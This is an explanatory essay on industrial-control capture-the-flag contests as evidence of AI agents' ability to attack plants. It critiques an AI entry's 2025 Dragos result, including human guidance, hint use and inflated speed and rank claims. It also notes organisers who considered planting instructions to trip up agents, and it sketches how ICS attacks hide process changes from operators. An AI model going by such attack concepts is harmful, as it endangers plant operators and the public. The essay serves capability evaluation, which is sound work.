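# Industrial control capture-the-flag competitions as tests of AI agents

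## Industrial control systems, capture-the-flag contests, and what a score is meant to show

An industrial control capture-the-flag competition (CTF) is a security contest about the computers that run factories, power grids and waterworks. Each task yields a secret string of text, called a flag, which contestants exchange for points. The DEF CON hacker conference hosts one of these contests in its ICS Village, the S4 industrial security conference has held others, and the security company Dragos runs one online every year. The organisers intended the contests for people, but AI agents now enter too. These agents are language models with software that lets them run commands and read the results. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agent finished sixth in that year's Dragos contest.

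A result like that suggests that the agent could also attack a working plant. How strong this evidence is depends on how plants work, what an attack on one involves, and what it takes to solve the contest tasks.

### How a plant controls its process

Plant equipment is a type of operational technology (OT). The US standards institute NIST defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do (*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, 2023). The term covers lifts and door locks as well as refineries. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process.

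The basic unit of such a system is the control loop. In a water tank that has to stay half full, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level that the operators want, and works out how far to open the inlet valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the process. The level changes, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. NIST puts the cycle time anywhere between milliseconds and minutes. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program, sets its outputs and starts over. Operators monitor the process and change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface. If they cannot see the tank itself, they depend on that screen, so an attacker who falsifies its data can hide a change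 to the process.

Hazardous processes often also have a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls, though some newer designs let the two communicate. Someone who takes over a tank's PLC has not necessarily disabled the equipment that would stop an overflow.

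Modbus is one of the standard industrial protocols through which controllers, screens and field devices exchange messages. Modbus-IDA's 2006 specification describes it as an application-layer messaging protocol, meaning it defines the content of the messages and leaves their transport to other network layers. NI's *Modbus Protocol in Depth* explains that a Modbus device keeps its data in four banks. Coils and discrete inputs hold on/off values, while holding registers and input registers hold numbers. Another computer, the master, sends requests to read any of the banks or to write to the coils and holding registers. Each request carries a code for the operation and an address for the data.

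Modbus lets vendors decide where inputs and outputs are located, according to EPICS's *Overview of Modbus*, part of the documentation for an open-source control toolkit. A register that holds a tank level at one site may therefore hold a motor speed at another. Traditional Modbus also does not verify who sent a command, and the Modbus Organization publishes a separate Modbus Security protocol to add authentication and protection against tampering. It therefore takes little skill to send a valid write command on an older network, but much more to know which value to write and how the process will respond, which the protocol documents do not explain.

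Operational technology (OT) also has different priorities from information technology (IT), the computers that handle an organisation's data. IT security puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first, while OT puts human safety first and the process second. IT staff can usually reboot a stuck server and install a security patch soon after its release. In a plant, a reboot may halt production, engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both vendor and owner test a software change before anyone installs it. NIST estimates that IT equipment lasts three to five years and OT equipment ten to fifteen or longer, so OT devices without encryption, error logs or password protection stay in service. But the two have grown more alike as plants have adopted standard operating systems, Ethernet and internet protocols, and an intruder with ordinary IT skills can get much of the way in through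 these.

### Getting in, and then attacking the process

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a paper for the training institute SANS, divides attacks on industrial sites into two stages, of which getting in is only the first. Its model adapts the Cyber Kill Chain, which analysts at Lockheed Martin devised in 2011 to break an intrusion into steps at which defenders could detect and stop it. The original chain describes an attack on an office network well enough, but Assante and Lee argued that it does not directly fit an attack tailored to an industrial process.

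In Stage 1, the intrusion, attackers research the target, prepare a means of entry, get into the network and set up a channel for keeping control. Then they explore, move between machines and collect information. Assante and Lee say that this stage corresponds most directly to an ordinary IT breach and that its purpose resembles espionage, because much of what attackers must learn about the industrial process is in engineering documents on the corporate network. If a plant has connected its control equipment directly to the internet, attackers can skip this stage.

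In Stage 2, the attackers use what they have learned to develop a capability for one particular installation. They test it on similar or identical equipment, which they may need to acquire if they want a serious effect, before delivering and executing it. Months can pass between the stages without the defenders seeing anything, because the development happens elsewhere.

The difficulty of Stage 2 depends on the effect the attackers want. Assante and Lee rate a simple disruption as significantly easier than manipulating a process in a designed way, and predictable physical damage requires manipulation. Disruption can even happen by accident, since an intruder may cause a communication card to fail just by scanning an industrial network for devices. "Could attack a plant" can therefore mean anything from causing a clumsy outage to making a planned change in a chemical process while the operators'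 screens look normal.

### How the contests work

Most CTFs use a puzzle-board format called Jeopardy, after the American quiz show. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, examined 22 notable contests closely and 879 statistically, and found this format typical. The organisers write a set of separate challenges that teams can tackle in almost any order. A challenge may provide files to download, a remote server to break into, or both. An artefact challenge provides only files, such as a recording of network traffic, a log or a compiled program, which the contestant analyses without interacting with a running target. Common categories include cryptography, web security, forensics and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

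Scoring is automatic because the contest software only checks whether the string a contestant submits matches the correct flag. No judge assesses the method, so a correct flag does not prove that the solution was correct. Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that when organisers use a phrase or a pun as the flag, a player who has recovered part of it may guess the rest. Many contests also reduce the points for a challenge as more teams solve it, so a contestant's total depends partly on the other entrants.

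In the attack-and-defence form, teams compete for control of machines that run vulnerable services. They break into other teams' machines while patching their own, and they score at regular intervals, perhaps every minute, for each machine they hold. The rules usually require the services to stay available, because otherwise a team could protect itself by switching everything off. Contests can combine the forms. For instance, DEF CON's *ICS Village CTF* listing describes a contest between attackers and defenders on a manufacturing network, along with puzzle-board challenges on OT.

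Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider the puzzle-board form, the most common kind of contest, "less representative of realistic security skillsets", although they say a careful choice of challenges can largely make up for this. Attack-and-defence contests are closer to real security work, but they are harder to run, carry more risk and are seldom open to the general public.

### What an AI entrant consists of

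An agent in a CTF is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model reads the task and writes a command. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer, and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. They repeat this until the agent finds a flag or reaches a limit. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report from Shanghai AI Lab, the sandbox ran Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and the agent could install more software and use the internet freely. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave agents only a command line, Python, and a tool for submitting answers, with three attempts at each challenge. For attack-and-defence matches, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) assigned two agents to each machine, one to attack and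 one to patch, and let them share information.

A score can depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two contests in March 2025 in which their organisation, Palisade Research, ran tracks for AI teams. At the first, the team that later entered the Dragos contest used a scaffold it had spent about 500 hours developing. Palisade entered Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent, with instructions for CTFs. Both solved 19 of the 20 challenges, all of which contestants could solve on their own computers. At the second contest, Palisade's agent solved 5 of 62 challenges and the other team's agent solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges involved a remote machine, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold to interact with one, so its score greatly understates the underlying model's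 ability.

### From a score to a forecast

Contests are practical for evaluators, partly because the tasks already exist. Petrov and Volkov count hundreds of CTFs a year, and *Beyond Success Rate*, from July 2026, still tests agents on Cybench, a collection of challenges from four earlier competitions for people. The tasks are also written by specialists, and an AI laboratory might struggle to hire those who write for the industrial contests. Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year* counts 33 challenges in the 2025 contest. Dragos staff wrote and tested them, following a plan that drew on both stages of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain.

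Contests also provide human results to compare with the agents'. "Ahead of nine tenths of the human teams" means more to a policymaker than a percentage on a benchmark, and the time people need for a challenge roughly measures its difficulty. But an agent's percentile depends on which teams are counted. The best agent at the second of the March 2025 contests came 859th, which put it in the top 10% of registered teams but only the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge.

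*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* calls well-chosen CTF challenges a "valuable proxy" for agents' cybersecurity capabilities that approximates their potential for real attacks. It acknowledges that a single challenge usually isolates a single skill, but says a suitable series can imitate a whole attack chain. Even so, the report uses CTFs mainly to judge how much AI helps a human attacker. It says evaluators need to test agents that act alone on the full sequence from reconnaissance to final action, in more realistic conditions.

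Applied to industrial contests, the inference has four premises:

1. The score reflects the agent's own work.
2. The challenges need the skills that an attack on a plant needs.
3. The targets behave like real equipment where it matters.
4. The answers were not already known.

A high score is taken to predict capability against a live environment, meaning a working industrial site with its real devices, process, safety systems and staff. Specialists in testing would call this a claim of predictive validity, which means that test scores predict performance on the real task the test represents.

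Each premise can fail. People may fetch the tasks for an agent, give it hints or submit its flags, in which case the score partly reflects their work. A contest may consist largely of ordinary forensics on files from an industrial setting, so that a high score is evidence about Stage 1 but little evidence about Stage 2. The third premise depends on fidelity, which is how closely a target behaves like the real equipment in the respects that decide whether an attack works. Software that imitates a PLC may answer every Modbus request correctly but have no tank to overflow and no communication card that fails under a careless scan. The last premise fails through contamination, when an agent has seen a challenge or its solution before or during the test. Contest culture makes this likely. Janse van Rensburg and Baker recommend that organisers release challenges and solutions afterwards, which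 helps students but makes the tasks harder to reuse as a test.

A conclusion can be true even when a premise offered for it is false, so an agent that looked up half its flags may still be dangerous. For the same reason, a low score gives little reassurance, though evaluators also use low scores to infer that a model lacks a capability. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, solved 11 of 50 CTF challenges, and concludes that the model lacked the offensive capabilities in question. That conclusion may well have been right, but Petrov and Volkov recall an older set of CTF tasks on which researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o. Another team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work on the agent around it.

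## What the industrial contests contain

Industrial contests use four kinds of challenge. Artefact challenges supply only files. Emulated devices are programs that imitate a controller or other equipment, so a contestant can send commands and watch the response. Physical rigs have real controllers, usually attached to a real or simulated process. In contests for new vulnerabilities, the target is a commercial product, and the contestant has to find a flaw its maker does not yet know about.

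Organisers plant the answers to artefact, emulated and physical challenges. A previously unknown vulnerability is instead a flaw already in the product, so an exploit for it may also work at industrial sites that run the same product.

### A contest on a working water plant

The SWaT Security Showdown of 2016 combined artefact challenges, emulated devices and a physical rig. Its target was Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) opened for research in 2015. The plant treats raw water in six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. Each stage has its own sensors, actuators and pair of PLCs. In *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security*, Antonioli, Ghaeini and colleagues (2017) describe how they designed and judged the contest. Entry was by invitation, with six teams attacking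 and six others defending.

The first round was an online puzzle board with 20 challenges worth 510 points, and each team had 48 hours. Four of the challenges were forensic. In one, contestants received a recording of network traffic and had to find the machine that was intercepting messages between two others. The flag was two numbers marking where in the recording the attack began and ended. This is a typical artefact challenge, in which the contestant only has to recognise an attack that has already happened.

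Five more challenges, worth 210 points, ran on emulated devices. A simulation on a cloud server reproduced four PLCs, an operator screen and two water tanks, with the same network addresses and industrial protocol as the plant. In one task, contestants had to make a simulated tank overflow by working out which devices controlled the flow in and out and then changing the right ones. The organisers gave hints about how the commands were encoded.

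The remaining challenges covered PLC programs, web security, hidden messages and trivia. The trivia questions, worth only 45 points, do not fit any of the four kinds because contestants answered them by reading the plant's documentation and research papers about it.

For the live round, each team got three hours on the plant itself, after a day on which its members could look round but not interfere. There were no flags. Teams chose goals, such as moving a valve or falsifying a sensor reading, and judges scored each attack with a formula:

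s = g × c × d × p

The base value *g* ranged from 100 points for a valve to 200 for false readings at the units that connect sensors to a PLC. The control factor *c* was 0.2 for an attacker who disturbed the process at random and 1 for one who could bring it to a value the judges named. The stealth factor was *d* = 2 − *x*/6, where *x* was the number of detection systems the attack set off. The last factor, *p*, was higher for teams that limited their tools. It was 2 for a "cybercriminal" with ordinary hacking tools but no engineering software, 1.5 for an "insider" with engineering software but no hacking tools, and 1 for an attacker with both.

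Suppose a team takes full control of a tank's water level, which has a base value of 160, and sets off three detection systems. It earns 160 × 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 480 points as a cybercriminal, or 240 as the fully equipped attacker. Scoring control of the process tests the skills of Stage 2, the attack on the process itself, much more closely than comparing strings does. Avoiding detection also took some knowledge of the physical process. One detection system watched network traffic, while another checked whether the readings made physical sense, for instance whether a tank's level agreed with the flow in and out of it.

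One team used the operator screen to override the PLC and change the chemical dosing. The judges stopped the attack before the water quality fell, and awarded points only for effects that the attacker could undo. The contest therefore did not test whether anyone could cause lasting damage, even though it used a working plant. A defending team objected that an attack from the operator screen was "boring", because an operator can do almost anything from there.

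The two rounds ranked the teams very differently. Two teams solved every online challenge, one of them in four hours, and they finished fourth and fifth at the plant. The team with the lowest online score, 66 points, finished first. With six teams, different scoring rules and only three hours each, the difference could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that online scores predict success on the real system. One attacking team reported that assumptions it had made online were wrong at the plant, which Antonioli and colleagues attributed to simplifications in the simulation. Their paper includes reference solutions to the five simulated challenges.

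SUTD still runs an industrial contest, the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS). SUTD marks 2026 as the contest's tenth anniversary, which dates its start to the year of the SWaT event. According to SUTD's *CISS 2026* (2026), the contest opened with a 48-hour online round in July, and finalists got four hours on live testbeds in September. Teams of up to eight took part remotely, and 70 teams had signed up by 8 July. The targets combined physical testbeds with "cyber twins", and the scenario led from a port's 5G network to a power-grid testbed and then to a ship's systems. The top three teams won between S$2,000 and S$5,000. In its announcement, SUTD does not explain how teams earned points or whether the challenges would become public.

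HM SecLab's *CISS 2025 Finals ICS CTF* (2025) gives the winners' account of the 2025 final. Before the team had access to the real systems in the Singapore laboratory, the organisers gave them the network layout, long equipment lists and a large set of traffic recordings. A real intruder would have to gather such information during Stage 1. The final therefore tested what a team could do with a plant it already knew a good deal about.

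### The S4 contests

The S4 conference in Florida held a three-day CTF on industrial security in 2015, although Antonioli and colleagues later believed that theirs was the first. Dale Peterson, who runs the conference, reports that over 30 teams played, most of them with only one member. In an easy challenge, worth 100 points, teams had to collect traffic from a switch in the room and find the office computer that seemed to be infected. In his *S4x15 CTF ICS Village Page* (2015), Peterson announced the release of sample flags from all five categories and recordings of the industrial traffic, including the attacks.

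The 2018 edition had 48 challenges. Booz Allen, a consulting firm whose staff competed, describes one in which a contestant used a flaw in a web application to obtain a username and an encrypted password, got through a firewall, and reached a PLC. The firewall and PLC were real, but the plant and its production line were fictional. The contestant could show that he had reached the controller but had no process to manipulate, so most of the work on a rig like this is ordinary IT intrusion.

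S4 dropped the CTF in 2020 because such contests had become common at industrial security events, according to the organiser's announcement on Cyware. The ICS Village, the group behind the DEF CON contest, revived it for the 2023 conference, which seems to be the latest edition. S4 has also held a challenge in detecting attacks rather than carrying them out.

In 2020 the conference switched to Pwn2Own Miami, an industrial edition of a contest that pays for previously unknown software flaws. The security company Trend Micro runs Pwn2Own through its Zero Day Initiative. According to Gorenc (2022), in *Pwn2Own Returns to Miami Beach for 2023*, contestants registered in advance and took part in person or remotely. For the 2023 edition they could choose to attack data gateways, "edge" software that collects data from remote equipment, or servers and clients for OPC UA, a standard that lets industrial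 products from different makers exchange data.

An attack on a server had to come from the contestant's own laptop over the contest network. It counted if it crashed the server, ran the contestant's code on it, stole a password or got past the check on trusted applications. An attack on a gateway or edge software counted only if it ran the contestant's code. The organisers set a random password of 12 to 16 characters and banned guessing it by brute force, so contestants had to find a flaw.

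Contestants develop their exploits beforehand and have only minutes to demonstrate them, as CyberScoop reported before the first edition. The event therefore shows whether an exploit works but not how long it took to find. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Miami 2023* (2023) records that the security company Claroty combined three bugs to run its own code on Softing's edgeAggregator, a commercial data-collection product. This earned $20,000 and 20 points towards the overall title, compared with $5,000 and 5 points for crashing a server. Only the first success in a category earned the full cash prize, but later ones still earned full points because a random draw decided the order of attempts.

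The contest paid for 24 new vulnerabilities in 2020 and 26 in 2022, and the organisers passed the research to the manufacturers so they could fix the flaws. Finding one of these vulnerabilities is better evidence of offensive skill than capturing a planted flag, because the product is real and nobody designed it to be solvable. But most of these targets are software that moves or stores plant data. According to The Daily Swig, the manufacturers supplied them in 2020 as virtual machine images, with no physical process attached. Finding a flaw in a gateway may get an attacker into a plant's network, but the attacker would still have most of Stage 2 to do.

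The 2023 edition appears to have been the last in Miami. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists seven categories for this October's contest, including phones, printers and AI coding agents, and none is industrial.

### Two contests at DEF CON

DEF CON hosts two industrial contests that are easy to confuse. The ICS Village CTF combines attack and defense on a manufacturing network with OT puzzles. DEF CON's most recent detailed listing, apparently for the 2024 conference, describes an in-person contest lasting 19 hours over three days. The listing doesn't include the number of challenges, the scoring rules or a policy on publication. It is also unclear from the listing whether real controllers run the manufacturing process.

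An earlier, undated announcement from the ICS Village describes a contest that began with multiple-choice questions on industrial control. Players had to get through them all to open the next part, which included analyzing a traffic recording. In another earlier year, DEF CON advertised a contest at the village built around three maritime consoles, one each for navigation, steering and propulsion, and ballast. The name "ICS Village CTF" has covered anything from a quiz to a physical rig, so a placing in it means little unless one knows the year.

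The other contest, Red Alert ICS, comes from a laboratory of the security company NSHC and has run since 2018. According to DEF CON's *Red Alert ICS*, participants must get through layers of security to reach real equipment from several manufacturers, then take complete control of it. The 2024 edition lasted 14 hours over three days and added maritime cyber ranges.

DomainTools' *DEF CON ICS CTF* (2018) is a participant's account of the first edition. The organisers laid out a miniature city, an aeroplane, several small controllers and at least two real PLCs on a table. One challenge involved a Modbus device, and players were instructed not to write to the PLC. The participant's team read the device's holding registers, noticed that part of the data looked like the start of an image file, and wrote a short program to extract the picture.

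This challenge used an industrial protocol, but players solved it by recognising a file format. They did not have to know what the registers of a particular installation mean. The author points out that an attacker on a real Modbus device probably would not know this.

Another challenge did include an effect on the process. The team had to send conflicting codes to the phones of two power-grid operators, who in the story would react against each other and shut down the town's electricity. The team got the phone numbers by exploiting a published flaw in Android's Bluetooth software. When the codes arrived, a siren went off. The organisers scripted the grid's response, so the team did not have to predict how a real grid would behave.

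More than 30 teams took part. The author and two friends, both incident responders at Facebook, had not planned to enter and started a day late. They were in first place by Saturday evening and lost the lead only in the last two hours. The team had some background in the energy sector, since the author had once worked as a cybersecurity analyst at a US national laboratory, but people with mainly IT security experience could evidently do very well.

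### The Dragos contest and a commercial challenge bank

The Dragos CTF lasts 48 hours, and anyone may enter, alone or in a team. In 2025, it drew nearly 2,000 players on over 1,200 teams. It is by far the largest of these contests, which makes it an appealing source of results from human players.

The designers of the Dragos contest start from a story. In the 2025 story, a fictional group called the Ember Jackals sent phishing emails to get into a company, moved through its network and then crossed into the control system. Volunteers from Dragos' staff turned these steps into challenges. Dragos' *Register to Play* describes the tasks as forensic and lists phishing emails, recordings of industrial traffic, Windows event logs, memory images, engineering diagrams and possibly PLC programs. Contestants mostly use these artefacts to reconstruct what the Ember Jackals did, as a defender would after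 an attack, rather than carry out the attack themselves.

Dragos assigns each challenge one of five difficulty levels. Wrong answers carry no penalty. Hints carry none at the three easier levels and deduct one point each at the two harder ones, a tiny amount given that the winning team had 19,899 points. Support staff also answered hundreds of private requests for help on Discord, giving anything from small nudges to tips on strategy. Two teams with nearly equal totals may therefore have needed very different amounts of help.

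Sources disagree on the number of challenges. Dragos counts 33, while Alias Robotics, the company behind the AI entry, counts 34 in *Dragos OT CTF 2025* and claims 32 solved. It is unclear whether Dragos releases its challenges, but a player, cvestone, republished questions, hints and files from 2025 in *251030_dragosCTF learning record*. One question asked for a figure from Dragos' annual report, and the hint directed players to the source.

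Companies also sell challenges in ready-made sets. Hack The Box, a training company, offers organisations a pack called ICS Security Essentials for assessing their staff. It covers industrial protocols, PLC security, OT network analysis and common weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A pack like this would be convenient for testing agents, because an evaluator could run it at any time. But Hack The Box's announcement omits the number of challenges, the time limit and the scoring, and leaves unclear whether the PLC challenges use a program file, an emulated controller or a real one.

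### What is on record

The table shows which kinds of challenge the organisers and participants have documented. "Unclear" means that the public descriptions do not settle the matter.

| Contest | Artefact | Emulated device | Physical rig | New vulnerability | Challenges published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT Security Showdown, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes, a working plant | Not required | In part, with solutions |
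| CISS, 2025 and 2026 | Traffic recordings supplied in 2025 | Cyber twins in 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| S4 CTF, 2015 and 2018 | Similar: players collected traffic themselves | Unclear | Real PLC, no plant | Unclear | Samples and recordings in 2015 |
| Pwn2Own Miami, 2020 to 2023 | No | No | No | Yes | Details go to the manufacturers |
| ICS Village CTF | Yes, in an undated edition | Unclear | Maritime consoles in an earlier year | Unclear | Unclear |
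| Red Alert ICS | Yes, in 2018 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear, though a player described two challenges |
| Dragos CTF, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A player republished material |
| Hack The Box ICS pack | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The gaps limit the use of these contests as tests. Without a list of challenges and their points, an evaluator cannot tell how much of a score came from trivia, how much from ordinary forensics and how much from control of a process. Publishing everything would solve this problem but cause contamination. Antonioli and colleagues published the number of challenges and points in each category of their online round, along with each team's results. Other organisers could publish the same information without releasing any challenge files.

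The best-documented contest is also one of the smallest, while the Dragos contest, which had 1,200 teams, seems to consist largely of artefacts. This is partly because any number of players can work on copies of the same file, whereas two teams on one water plant would interfere with each other. SUTD also needed judges and a laboratory engineer present throughout. The contests with the most human players to compare agents against are therefore likely to be the least like working on a running plant.

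### Rules on AI entrants

None of the industrial contests has a clearly documented rule that admits, bans or separately ranks AI agents. SUTD's 2026 announcement does not mention them, although its briefings for contestants may. DEF CON's listings for its two industrial contests do not mention them either. Dragos named only the top five teams in its account of the 2025 results and did not mention AI, although the makers of one AI agent say it finished sixth.

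General security contests have begun to set such rules, but the rules differ. EPFL (2026) reports that the final of LakeCTF 2026 in Switzerland, which ten teams attended in person, banned language models. UMassCTF (2026) kept its regular division and added an "Old Fashioned" one, with identical challenges, for people who want to play without AI. Its organisers considered it too invasive to hide instructions in the challenges that would trip up agents, or to make players install monitoring software, as had been proposed to them. In CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF*, entrants build agents that solve challenges without human intervention.

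Some organisers try to design challenges that language models can't easily solve. At a final held during DEF CON Singapore in April 2026, 50 contestants had six hours for five challenges. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (uzyn, 2026), a finalist's account, reports that the organisers had worked hard to keep language models from solving the challenges easily, and that holding the final in one room gave them more freedom in the design. Pwn2Own has also restricted entry. This year's contest in Ireland accepts at most 80 entries, mainly from people who have already earned $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative. Childs says the reason is an overwhelming number of registrations for the previous event and does not attribute it to AI.

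The industrial contests' lack of rules on AI use affects the human teams' scores as much as the agents'. If people may use AI without saying so, a leaderboard no longer shows how well people do on their own, and an agent that beats most teams may have beaten people who were using a similar agent. UMassCTF's two divisions would allow a cleaner comparison, provided players in the "Old Fashioned" division keep to the rules. The 2016 SWaT contest and the 2018 Red Alert ICS contest avoid this problem because they predate capable language models, but only 6 teams competed in the first and a little over 30 in the second.

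## What a leaderboard score measures: the AI entry in the Dragos contest of 2025

The first premise is that the score reflects the agent's own work. The AI entry in the 2025 Dragos contest is the best case for checking this, because its makers described the run in detail and Dragos published its own account of the results. The entrant was Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source scaffold from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. It ran mainly on alias1, the company's own language model for security work, which it sells by subscription.

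### The run

The 48-hour contest opened on 29 October 2025. CAI started slowly for a leading team, with 2,900 points after two hours compared with 7,300 for Gr1dGuardi4ns, the Australian team that eventually won. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attributed the slow start to several short early challenges that needed extra work from the people running the agent.

CAI sped up between hours 3 and 7. It reached 10,000 points after 5.42 hours, before any other team in the final top ten, and took first place at hour 7 with 11,700. It still led at hour 8 with 13,300 points, but Gr1dGuardi4ns had retaken the lead by hour 10. CAI solved its last challenge 20.3 hours into the contest, and its operators paused it at hour 24. It had solved 32 of 34 challenges by then, worth 18,900 points, and finished sixth.

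The table shows how the top six teams progressed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took the figures from the official leaderboard and left out deductions for hints.

| Team | Final place | Hours to 10,000 points | Points at hour 24 | Final points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gr1dGuardi4ns | 1 | 7.47 | 18,900 | 19,900 |
| hxteam | 2 | 20.37 | 11,500 | 19,900 |
| OTóż.to | 3 | 7.13 | 14,700 | 19,900 |
| Adamastor | 4 | 5.59 | 16,300 | 18,900 |
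| TugaPwners | 5 | 5.84 | 12,900 | 18,900 |
| CAI | 6 | 5.42 | 18,900 | 18,900 |

The sources disagree about the results as well as about whether there were 33 or 34 challenges. Dragos reports that the top three teams solved every challenge, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that nobody solved a 600-point task called "Kiddy Tags – 1". Players did see the task, since cvestone's record of the contest includes its text and hints, but neither account explains the difference. On either count, the top three teams solved one challenge that CAI did not, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues identify as the 1,000-point "Moot Force".

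### What the people did

Alias Robotics' promotional case study, *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025*, describes CAI as running in "fully automated mode". But the paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who work for the same company, calls the run automated but "not fully autonomous". People fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave what the paper calls minimal hints. They also sometimes added other companies' models to vary the reasoning.

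Fetching a file and pasting in a flag take no security skill, and software can do both. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes a contest in March 2025 in which the company's model, Claude, had tools to read challenge files and submit flags. The researcher in charge started the script and went back to moving house, and Claude solved 19 of the 20 challenges. A human go-between can slow an agent down. On one of the Dragos tasks, the server recorded CAI's flag about two minutes after the agent had finished working. Having a person handle files and flags therefore makes a score slightly less reliable as evidence of speed, but doesn't weaken it as evidence of skill.

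Guidance is a bigger problem, because someone who tells an agent that it is searching the wrong file may have done the hard part of the challenge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe their guidance as minor but do not count how many challenges received it. They could, since they logged every command and every exchange with the model, with timestamps. The number of challenges that CAI solved with no guidance would be better evidence for the first premise than its final rank. Without that number, 32 is only an upper limit on how many challenges the agent solved alone.

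Guidance did have limits, however. The operators helped with Moot Force and the agent still failed to solve it.

If the AI entry solved some challenges only after another company's model was added, the score overstates what alias1 can do. The added models matter less when the score is used as evidence about AI agents in general, because an attacker could combine models too.

### Every hint

The operators also opened every available hint as soon as CAI attempted a challenge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues explain that they wanted to observe the agent with the sort of background information analysts have during a real incident. They accepted the point deductions for the hints, which they say lowered the final score.

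Each hint deducted at most one point. Dragos reports that Gr1dGuardi4ns won with 19,899 points after one hint, and hxteam finished with 19,898 after two. Third-placed OTóż.to took two more hints than hxteam, which should have left it with 19,896 points, but Dragos gives its total as 19,886. That is still only 13 points below the winners' total.

The help could be worth far more than the penalty for using it. In one challenge, players had to repair a damaged recording of network traffic. A player who opened all the hints that cvestone copied had most of a method, because they covered which part was damaged, what to rebuild, and where to find the source code that explained the timestamp.

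These hints carried no point penalty, so every team could use them. CAI also opened all the hints that did carry a penalty, unlike its closest rivals. The top two teams opened three of those between them, and the fourth and fifth can't have opened any, because they finished on exactly 18,900 points. CAI therefore earned its score with every hint, and there is no matching run without them to show how much they helped.

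### Why CAI came sixth

CAI finished sixth, 1,000 points behind the top three, a gap equal to the value of Moot Force. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present this as an achievement "despite a 24-hour pause and cumulative hint penalties", but neither the pause nor the penalties explain the gap. When the operators stopped CAI, it had already tried and failed both of its remaining tasks and had not scored for almost four hours.

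The paper gives two reasons for the pause. The methods section presents the 24-hour limit as a design decision meant to keep the experiment reproducible. According to the limitations section, the operators stopped because returns were diminishing, resources were a consideration, and the last challenges needed knowledge or insight that the agent lacked.

A second day might still have helped CAI. Gr1dGuardi4ns also had 18,900 points at hour 24 and gained its last 1,000 after that. But nothing in the published account suggests that CAI was close to a solution.

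The hints may explain why CAI came sixth out of 1,200 teams instead of fourth. Adamastor and TugaPwners also solved 32 challenges, and both reached 18,900 points later than CAI did. If Dragos breaks ties by time, CAI would have finished ahead of both if it had no deductions. The partial record by cvestone contains six hints that each deduct a point, so an entrant that opened every hint would have lost at least six points, which can be enough to drop two places.

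Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also use the second half of the contest as evidence that people have more endurance. They calculate that CAI earned 176 points an hour after hour 7, compared with an average of 245 for the top five teams. But CAI's rate is low mostly because they divide its points by all 41 remaining hours, including 24 when the agent was switched off. Between hour 7 and its last solve, CAI earned 7,200 points in 13.3 hours, or about 540 an hour.

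### The claim that CAI was 37% faster

Alias Robotics emphasises above all that CAI was 37% faster than elite human teams. This figure comes from dividing 10,000 points by the time each team took to earn them. CAI took 5.42 hours, a rate of 1,846 points an hour, which is 37% more than the average of 1,347 for the five teams that finished above it.

One slow team, hxteam, lowers this average considerably. It needed 20.37 hours to reach 10,000 points, a rate of 491 an hour. The other four teams average about 1,561 points an hour, and CAI's lead shrinks to 18% when measured against them alone. Adamastor, the fastest of the five, scored 1,789 points an hour. CAI beat it by 3%, or about ten minutes in five and a half hours.

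CAI earned points much faster than a typical leading team and about as fast as the fastest. Its rate was 32% higher than that of OTóż.to, the middle team of the five, which earned 1,402 points an hour.

An error in the paper disadvantages the company by making CAI's lead in hours look smaller than it was. One table gives the five teams' average time to 10,000 points as 9.28 hours, and another gives 6.43. The individual times average 9.28, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use 6.43 in their conclusion.

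Speed to 10,000 points is also a poor guide to the final ranking. hxteam was by far the slowest of the six to reach that score but finished second.

Later publications made larger claims. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), a follow-up about five contests, repeats the 37% and lists "Rank 1" at Dragos among the agent's victories, although its own table gives the agent's final place as sixth. It also reports that CAI sustained 2,414 points an hour. At that rate, the agent would have reached 10,000 points in a little over four hours.

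*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University white paper, cites the 37% as evidence of agents' progress, but mentions that CAI's advantage in the opening hours did not last until the final standings.

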